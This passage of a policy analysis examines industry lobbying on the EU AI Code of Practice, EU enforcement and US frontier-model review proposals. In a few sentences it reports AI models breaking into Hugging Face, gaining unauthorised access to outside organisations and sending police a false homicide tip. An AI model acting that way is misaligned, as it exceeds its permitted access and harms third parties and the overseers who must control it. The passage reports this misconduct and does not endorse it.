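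Opinions of the process varied even among people outside the industry. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that it could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act had not required the Commission to include civil society. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised its inclusiveness but struggled with its speed and the technical knowledge it demanded. Those obstacles favour large companies even when everyone has the same formal rights, since many civil society groups had one or two people following the whole process.

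### What the investigation can establish

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl interviewed insiders and obtained confidential lobbying papers, including some that Google and Microsoft had sent to national governments. They concluded that the largest technology companies had used "structural advantages" to get a much weaker Code.

The evidence that developers had more access than others is fairly strong. Several participants described the meetings under their own names, and no one disputes that separate workshops took place, although the Commission later denied that technology companies had more access. The evidence that access changed the text is weaker. It consists mainly of requests that companies made before the third draft and that the third draft then included.

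The drafters may have had other reasons for those changes. The United States government was also pressing the Commission, and its mission to the EU sent a letter calling the Code too burdensome. The Commission also wanted lighter regulation by then. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". She said this a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code. The companies may have persuaded her, or the Commission may already have agreed with them.

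Both organisations also campaign against corporate influence, and most of the people they quote wanted a stricter Code. The organisations don't count the requests that the chairs turned down, so readers can't tell how often lobbying succeeded. They published more than two months before the final Code, which reversed some of the changes they had criticised.

### Three provisions from draft to final text

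| Provision | What companies wanted | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, illegal discrimination | To make it an optional risk | Optional | Not one of the four mandatory risks, but signatories must consider whether it is systemic |
| Copyright checks on datasets from other companies | To drop the proposed due diligence | "Reasonable efforts" to obtain information | No such duty |
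| Outside evaluation of the riskiest models | Less of it | Required before release, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |

The second draft included large-scale, illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that developers of the most capable models had to assess and reduce. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for this risk to become optional, and the third draft made that change. The identical wording shows that the two rivals coordinated or copied from a common source, but not that their text persuaded the chairs.

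The final Code requires signatories to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale hacking, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider broader types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and identify any that their model could pose on a systemic scale. The Code gives discrimination as an example. Google and Microsoft therefore kept most of what they had asked for, but signatories can't ignore these broader risks altogether.

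The companies had a legal argument as well as a commercial interest. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and discrimination arguably falls outside that definition because a small, old model can also discriminate on a large scale. But the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination among the possible systemic risks. A conscientious drafter could have decided either way, so this change is weaker evidence of industry pressure than it looks.

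The companies gained more on copyright. The second draft would have required developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof". The third draft would have required only reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information, and the final Code dropped the requirement.

Under the second draft, a developer that bought a collection of books from a data broker would have had to look into where the broker got them. Under the final Code, signatories are expected to respect paywalls and avoid known piracy sites, but only when they collect material from the web themselves or have someone do it for them. Copyright law still applies to purchased books, so an author can sue, but the author first has to find out that the developer used them. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European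 Writers' Council complained about this in the investigation: "they never asked, and now we have to prove they used it".

The final Code is firmer than the third draft on another copyright issue, models reproducing protected work. The third draft referred to reasonable efforts to reduce that risk. The final version requires appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards to prevent it, and signatories must also ban infringing uses in their terms of service. Reading only the April investigation would give the impression that the companies had won this point.

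The final Code kept the third draft's requirement for outside evaluation but narrowed it slightly, from risk assessments to model evaluations. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

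Established developers can use the first exception more easily because they can compare a new model with their own earlier ones, which they know thoroughly. A newcomer has no earlier models and may not know enough about a competitor's to make the comparison, in which case it has to pay for an evaluation that an established firm can avoid. The exception is sensible, since retesting near-identical models would waste the time of the few qualified evaluators, but it is one of the few places where the Code could entrench incumbents.

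The results roughly follow how hard the companies fought. A non-profit representative told the investigators that industry had resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". One would expect that pattern if lobbying worked. But three provisions are a small sample, and the first and third come from a debate in which both sides could base arguments on the Act itself.

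### The consultants and the Ombudsman

The AI Office hired three organisations to help run the process: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had helped estimate the AI Act's compliance costs. All three had ties to companies that the Code would cover. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a "Microsoft Partner of the Year" award in 2024, while it was working on the Code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services and calls itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CEPS's corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

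Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected the contractors under its own rules on conflicting interests, as Kroet (2025) reported that June in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. They had a partial precedent, because in 2020 the Ombudsman had warned against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

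How much the consultants' ties to technology firms matter depends on what work they did. Insiders said the consultants managed communications and prepared meetings, which gives little power over the text. But the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Hundreds of organisations commented, so whoever writes the summary can decide which objections the drafters notice. Nobody has shown that a summary was slanted. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that ties to technology firms do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could be politically problematic.

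The complaint seems to have produced no published finding. In The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho describes three ongoing inquiries about AI, none of which concerns the consultants.

One of the three concerns the Code. The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy used to develop a model, and a Member of the European Parliament complained that the Code allows exceptions. Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, and has since asked the Commission to be clearer about how the Code relates to the Act. Comparing the Code with the Act is a better test of weakening than comparing drafts, because drafters may soften a proposal for good reasons, but a voluntary code has no authority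 to excuse companies from the law it is supposed to explain.

### Signatures as leverage

Google also complained about the process, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other organisations did outnumber developers by roughly ten to one. That would matter when participants voted on which questions to discuss, but it mattered less for the text, which the chairs wrote without a vote after hearing from developers separately.

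The chairs' independence is a better defence of the Code. None of them worked for a developer at the time, and some, such as Yoshua Bengio, had publicly called for strict regulation, so a company couldn't simply write its preferred clause into the draft. But the chairs still had to produce something that companies would sign. One civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" without the companies' signatures, so the drafters would give them "enough to get them to sign". Meta had already said that it wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation.

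The AI Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself if the Code was late or inadequate. The companies had some leverage because imposing rules would have taken time and probably caused a quarrel with Washington, but they could not escape regulation by refusing to cooperate.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote on 30 June that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as drafting ended. Participants had submitted their final comments in March, so if this account is correct, the companies could press their case when most of their critics no longer could. The article is an opinion piece by two critics of the process, and the final text doesn't settle whether they are right, because it moved toward the companies' position on purchased datasets and away from it on infringing output.

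About two dozen companies had signed the code by early August 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no large Chinese developer. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It still had to meet the Act's transparency and copyright requirements in another way.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", which was also the companies' objection to the second draft. The refusal is consistent both with a critic's reading, that Meta had been bluffing about what it would accept, and with a defender's, that the chairs had stood firm. The list of signatories is no more conclusive, because a company signs when the Code is less trouble than the alternative, which can be true whether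 the Code is strict or weak.

Signing the Code benefited developers. During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. The AI Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Two days earlier, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported OpenAI's explanation of how its practices matched the Code.

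The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes supervision before then as very cooperative. In the new requests, the AI Office assumed that a provider had either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters "another way". If the AI Office keeps to that approach, the Code will be the standard for all providers, including those that never agreed to it, such as Meta. Whatever the companies gained or lost in the drafting will then apply to those providers too.

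The first hard case had already arisen in July, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. OpenAI has signed the Code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach connected with a model it covers.

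The Act may not cover the incident, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not describe a break-in well. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disagreed about the Act's reach. If the incident is exempt, the gap is in the Act rather than the Code, and the chairs could not have closed it however much they resisted lobbying in 2025.

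The AI Office has still investigated, sending requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Industry had resisted the external evaluation duty during the drafting.

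In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December it was assessing their answers and could open formal investigations that month, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A regulator that did whatever the largest developers wanted would not have done this, though sending questions is much easier for an agency than imposing a fine.

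The AI Office may lack the staff to go much further. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Three advocacy groups, joined by two Members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked for the capacity to check those declarations, for example on compute and test results. Without it, the provisions that survived the lobbying depend on companies reporting honestly.

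### Smaller European companies

Small European companies that build models are usually well below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so only the Code's transparency and copyright chapters concern them. The transparency chapter includes a standard form, which is cheaper than hiring lawyers to work out what the Act requires. Dropping the due-diligence duty for third-party datasets helped small builders as well as Google and Microsoft, since a firm that can't afford to crawl the web is more likely to rely on such datasets. Several small European developers signed the Code, including Pleias in France and Almawave in Italy.

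Mistral, the best-known European developer, had more at stake because it competes near the frontier. It attended the provider workshops, and in early July 2025 its chief executive joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act for two years. Mistral signed the Code days later. Its position was closer to that of the American companies than to a startup's, although it had much less revenue than they did. Small and medium-sized signatories can ask the AI Office for help with some of the safety chapter, but a company can outgrow that category while still earning far less than OpenAI.

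Companies that build products on other developers' models had the weakest position in the drafting. They were not part of the provider workshops, and they had the most to lose from a Code that required less of model developers. Civil society groups protested that the third draft shifted the assessment of some risks onto these companies. For example, if the developer of an American model doesn't test it for discrimination, a ten-person firm in Lisbon that sells recruitment software based on the model has to do so, with fewer staff and no access to the training data. Moving the duty may save the developer very little and cost its customers a great deal in total, because each of them has to repeat the work.

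The AI Office has since opened a channel through which these firms can report a model provider that doesn't give them adequate documentation. A firm that depends on one provider may hesitate to use it, and the channel can't restore a test that the final Code left to the developer's judgement.

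## Industry influence on model review and standards bodies in the United States

The US federal government left less of a public record in 2026 than the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice had. The White House kept its main review framework secret. In under four months, the government went from forcing a leading developer's models off the market to endorsing the developers' promise to police themselves.

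### Federal action from June to October 2026

| Step | Who wrote it | Who saw it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | The White House | Everyone | Federal agencies |
| Export controls, 12 June | The Commerce Department | Anthropic, as their target | Anthropic |
| Review framework, August | Federal agencies, under orders to work with developers | Companies that the White House briefed | Nobody, formally |
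| Safety accord, 29 September | Unclear; Trump and company executives signed it | Everyone, since Trump posted it online | Nobody, legally |
| Demand for incident reports, October | The White House's Super Intelligence Force | Everyone | AI companies, according to the White House |

The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days to design "a voluntary framework with AI developers". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers therefore got a say in the procedure but no formal say in the threshold for coverage.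 The order stated that its provisions on frontier models did not authorise mandatory licensing.

In late May, the White House abruptly postponed an order almost identical to the one it later signed, after it had invited AI executives to the ceremony, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The May draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, while some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30 days, which closed 60 days of the 76-day gap between the draft and what those officials wanted. This is the clearest sign of weakening in the sequence, though an administration that already disliked regulation may not have needed much persuading.

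Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such controls normally limit foreign access, but these forced Anthropic to withdraw both models from public use. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they returned. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration later approved a broad launch, which took place on 9 July.

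The June order led to the unpublished framework that the White House presented to companies on 4 August. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those present. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, 2026). They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The signatories included Public Citizen, which usually wants more regulation of business, and Americans for Prosperity, which usually wants less.

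The September accord was public but demanded little. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and promised to try to keep their tools from hacking into other systems. Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attended the meeting. Trump compared the agreement to a constitution, but it sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. The auditors would also measure a system against its developer's intentions, much as the state laws start from the developer's own framework, so a system could pass while posing a risk that the public would reject.

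Trump told reporters that day that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. He announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip and improperly interacted with government websites. The Force responded that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, called this a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after Trump had endorsed a voluntary system. They cited no statute that would let the Force punish a company for failing to report an incident.

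### State control or industry control

The export controls are the strongest evidence against the view that frontier developers run federal AI policy, since an agency under Anthropic's influence would be unlikely to have pulled Anthropic's best models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the president now controls which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. According to the paper, OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because it had just seen what happened to a competitor. The think tank opposes Trump on most things, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

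Retaliation against Anthropic or real alarm about Mythos explains the episode at least as well as capture, in which OpenAI would have used the state against a competitor. Retaliation would be the inverse of capture that *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* describes. Some facts do fit the capture explanation. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for classified systems just after the government moved against Anthropic over a similar one. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. But none of this shows that OpenAI asked for the export controls, and the government restricted OpenAI's own model two weeks later.

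The government can control individual releases even while industry influences the general rules. The 30-day limit, the voluntary framework and the accord all formally require little of developers. The government keeps its power by acting case by case, which gives companies good reason to stay on good terms with the White House. A laboratory whose chief executive can ask an official what the unpublished standard means has an advantage over one whose chief executive can't, even if neither laboratory wrote the standard. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release a similar one.

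The controls are therefore strong evidence against the claim that the leading developers, as a group, decide what the government does, but weaker evidence against the claim that well-connected companies get better treatment. Outsiders could test the second claim if the government published the framework and a list of the models it had reviewed, with the length of each delay.

### The proposal for a FINRA-style body

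Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more predictable system on 14 July, a month after the export controls. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Its members fund it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a new body to review frontier models. Its funding would "likely mostly come from industry" because it would need expensive staff and computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Laboratories would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before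 its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis does not set a date for this change or say who would decide that the tests were effective.

The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and it would update the benchmarks regularly. Unlike the 10^26 threshold, benchmarks could identify powerful models that took little computation to train. Models from startups and universities would be exempt if they fell below the benchmarks, but the rules could apply to any frontier model, open or closed, American or foreign. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

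Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's AI standards proposal, according to Peers in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The SEC would supervise the new body. According to Fortune (2026), no other federal agency has a law that expressly lets it hand powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them.

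Rival developers may support such a body because they expect to control it, or because they prefer any published procedure to another surprise from the Commerce Department. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that officials privately admitted that fears about hacking had already forced them to improvise regulation twice that summer. A company can plan a launch around a 30-day review more easily than around an order that arrives after release.

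### Where control could pass to the members

Three specialists, two of them former senior government AI officials, identified five unresolved questions about the plan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. They still thought a FINRA-style body could be reasonable. Their questions also help show where the companies under review could gain control.

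They compare the plan's independence with that of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that packaged mortgages into bonds paid agencies to rate those bonds, and could take their business to a more generous agency if they disliked a rating. The comparison fits a market of competing assessors, such as the licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, better than it fits Hassabis's plan, because a laboratory couldn't choose a different reviewer once review by a single body became compulsory.

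During the voluntary phase, a laboratory could leave the review body. FINRA collects fees from more than 3,000 firms, so losing one hardly affects its budget. But if five laboratories split the cost of a $500 million AI body equally, any one of them could remove $100 million by leaving, and the body's director would know this when deciding whether to fail that laboratory's model. Congress could reduce this danger by making the fees compulsory from the start, even while review remained voluntary.

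The Council on Foreign Relations paper proposes a stricter separation of funding. Funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while developers would pay for shared testing equipment. This seems affordable, because writing specifications costs far less than running large tests. The people who write the specifications would still not be fully independent, since they might hope to work for a developer later.

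Industry can also gain control through the board. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber the industry's representatives, but Hassabis specified no such majority. Even a public majority can erode through "composition drift", in which public members acquire conflicts of interest. Suppose a board has six public members and five from industry. If two of the public members take consulting work from laboratories, the formal count is still six to five, but only four members have no financial tie to the companies.

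Developers would have the most direct influence over measurement. Hassabis wanted the body to develop its tests "in consultation with Frontier Labs" at first, then gain enough skill to write secret tests that no laboratory could train a model to pass. The early tests would matter most because they would supply the evidence for making review compulsory. If they were too easy, every laboratory would pass and the system would appear to work. The benchmarks for frontier status would also divide the industry. A low bar would include smaller rivals and a high one would exclude capable followers, though Hassabis thought companies would see the frontier label as prestigious. The council's authors add that there is no settled science of frontier assessment, so an honest official might struggle to tell a self-serving suggestion from a sound one.

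Developers now decide, release by release, whether outsiders may test their models, and they require testers to sign non-disclosure agreements. A review body that relied on this arrangement could examine only what its member companies chose to show it, even if its board were independent. It would also compete with those companies for the few people who know how to run the tests.

Secrecy could hide favouritism. The body would have to classify test results that would be useful to an attacker, so the public couldn't check whether it had treated two laboratories alike. It could still publish its rules, its votes and the time each review took without revealing dangerous information. Its legitimacy partly depends on such openness, because allied governments, the authors expect, will be reluctant to accept a body that American companies pay for as the judge of international standards. The authors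 also expect the public to distrust a body that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.

Federal supervision doesn't guarantee that a self-regulatory body will serve the public. The New York Stock Exchange's members fixed minimum commissions from 1792, and the SEC, founded in 1934, let the practice continue until 1975. Throughout that time, investors paid more than they would have under competition. The SEC knew the securities business well, but it would start with much less knowledge of AI models than the companies that paid for the new body, and might have to ask them what counts as a reasonable test.

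### Amodei's essay and OpenAI's call for international standards

By September the leading developers were discussing the pace of AI development as well as the testing of finished models. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the break-in at Hugging Face showed what a more capable group of AI agents might do. Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

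Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* the political scientist Karpf (2026) called the plan a set of proposals that all benefit Anthropic. Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public, and a leader has less to lose from a slower race than a company trying to catch up. Amodei's own case for coordination gives this objection some support. He argues that coordination could let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is more reassuring to a laboratory's investors than to its would-be competitors.

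Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while earning large fees from the company. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and expects that an evaluator doing similar work alongside its employees for $80,000 will eventually apply for one. Paying evaluators as much as employees would require money that may come from Anthropic's investors. Amodei wanted governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's step. Such a law would answer part of the objection if it also settled who hires and pays the evaluators.

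OpenAI put more emphasis on international standards. Axios compared Altman's proposed forum with the International Atomic Energy Agency, Hassabis's body with FINRA, and Amodei's earlier plan with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It found that all three wanted outside testing before release and a body with international reach whose terms the United States would set.

These models distribute control differently. Governments fund the International Atomic Energy Agency, while brokers fund FINRA. Public funding doesn't prevent an agency from depending on a company's staff, however. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. An American-led standards forum could also extend the influence of American companies abroad. If the first tests came out of consultations with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, a developer such as Mistral would have to meet standards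 that its competitors had helped write. That could still be better for safety than having no common tests, and Mistral might prefer one demanding international test to ten national ones.

### The proposed antitrust exemption

To limit the rate of progress, competitors would have to agree to hold back products, which American antitrust law normally forbids. Developers asked Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration accused them of trying to keep competitors out, which is further evidence that the government does not do whatever developers want.

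Members of Congress had already drafted exemptions. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced by Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, concerns "the sharing of artificial intelligence frontier model risks". In a statement published by Senator Banks's office (2026), a Google vice-president welcomed the bill because it would let companies share threat intelligence and collaborate on standards and benchmarks. Benchmarks are more commercially sensitive than threat warnings because, under a plan like Hassabis's, they would determine which companies must undergo review.

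Representative Bob Latta's version went further and addressed coordinated delay. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Latta offered to the annual defence bill, would protect two or more organisations that exchange information or assistance about an AI security risk, in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose. A second clause would protect exchanges made exclusively for "coordinating strategies to reduce" such risks, and it lists delay as a method. But the clause protects the exchange of information or assistance, so a court might still treat an agreement to withhold a product as a separate act. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year.

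Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Critics have reason to fear a cartel. Suppose two leading laboratories each spend $4 billion on a new model every six months, and neither wins customers from the other because both improve equally. If they agree to skip a round, each saves $4 billion and loses no customers to the other. They save this money whether or not the next models would have been dangerous, so their willingness to sign is weak evidence of danger.

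A third laboratory that hadn't signed could use those six months to catch up, so the leaders would want it to pause too. A sincere safety pact would also look like a cartel in this respect, because a pause that leaves out a capable developer doesn't remove the risk. Outsiders could learn more from what triggers the pause. If it starts only when an independent evaluator finds a specified danger, and work resumes once the developers have dealt with it, the companies have less room to stop whenever competition becomes expensive.

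The reply to the cartel charge is that even a sincere pact could be illegal without legal protection. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but condemn agreements to limit output without examining the justification. Courts could treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output. Even a court that weighed benefits might not count safety among them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main antitrust statute.

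The risk of a pause depends on its design. A laboratory that decides by itself to stop has made no agreement and faces little risk. A formal pact with monitoring and penalties carries the most risk, although it would need those features to work. A middle option is for each laboratory to sign a separate contract with an auditor that runs the tests and orders any pause. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one laboratory's failed test would still hold back another's product.

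Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, did not think an antitrust exemption was justified. The Chamber published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* on 17 November 2026. The most common answer was that existing law could handle legitimate cooperation, though guidance from federal agencies would help. One expert recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Chamber published the answers without names or numbers, so they are only a rough guide to expert opinion.

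A letter from the Justice Department might reassure laboratories' lawyers enough for the laboratories to warn one another about a new attack or agree on a test for biological risks. It would offer less reassurance about a binding pause, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. The claim that rivals cannot lawfully coordinate without an antitrust exemption is therefore much stronger for a pause than for safety cooperation in general.

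Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption and prefers a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent companies from using it to hide collusion. Congress could also require developers to stop when a model passed a specified danger threshold. Companies that obeyed such a law would not be conspiring, so they would need no exemption, and legislators would make the decision to slow down. Developers could still influence when the duty applied if they helped write the tests for the threshold.

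## How developers' view of risk shapes what regulators look for

Whoever writes a danger threshold must first decide which dangers count. Since 2023 the leading closed developers have largely agreed that the worst risks come from a few very advanced models, which could help people build weapons or break into computers, or could escape human control. Many officials now think so too. They may have weighed the evidence and found it convincing, or they may have picked up the view from the people they work with, which is called cognitive capture.

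### How bank regulators came to think like banks

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the legal scholar James Kwak studies how this could happen in American banking. In the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, federal regulators mostly gave banks what they wanted. For example, while a California customer was suing Citibank over credit card late fees, the main regulator of national banks proposed a rule classifying such fees as "interest", which put them beyond the reach of California law. Yet Kwak hesitates to call this capture in the strict sense, because many regulators sincerely believed that freer markets would make credit cheaper, and famous economists agreed with them.

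Kwak describes three influences that work without bribes or arguments. Regulators more readily adopt a position when it comes from people they see as members of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status) or people they know (relationships). In 2010, Kwak writes, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. A bank executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's regulator.

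Experiments support each influence. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, though the army had assigned them to platoons at random. Players in a bargaining game offered more money to people the researchers had labelled "stars", also more or less at random. Supermarket cashiers' speed depended on the speed of the colleagues who could see them, but only if they often shared shifts. None of these experiments involved regulators, so we can't tell from them how far such influences change policy.

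Kwak expects the social influences behind cultural capture to matter most where regulators resemble the industry's representatives and know them socially, where the industry has high status and an admirable purpose, and where the issues are so technical that officials rely on people they trust. AI policy meets most of these conditions. It would also meet them if the developers were right about risk, which is why Kwak's theory is so hard to test. In his blog post *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) recalled that the hard part was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology".

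### Staff, money, tests and words

People who move between government and companies could carry a shared identity with them. Wei and colleagues heard that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry. They also heard that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had become a policy executive at Microsoft, and that Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's AI forums. Companies have also funded positions for technical staff in Congress.

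Staff at a government safety institute may identify with people at AI companies for reasons that have little to do with industry. Someone who joins because they fear catastrophe may feel closer to an Anthropic employee with the same fear than to a civil rights lawyer. But a sense of mission can also protect an agency from capture. Kwak notes that people often cite the Environmental Protection Agency as an agency that industry has not captured, and that its recruits probably arrive with strong views about the environment.

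Recent changes at CAISI, the American evaluator, suggest political influence more than industry influence. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). His predecessor, Collin Burns, had lasted less than a week (24matins, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va*, 2026). By November the centre had been renamed CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). An evaluator this unstable will struggle to form its own view of risk, and while it doesn't publish its research, outsiders can't compare that view with the developers'.

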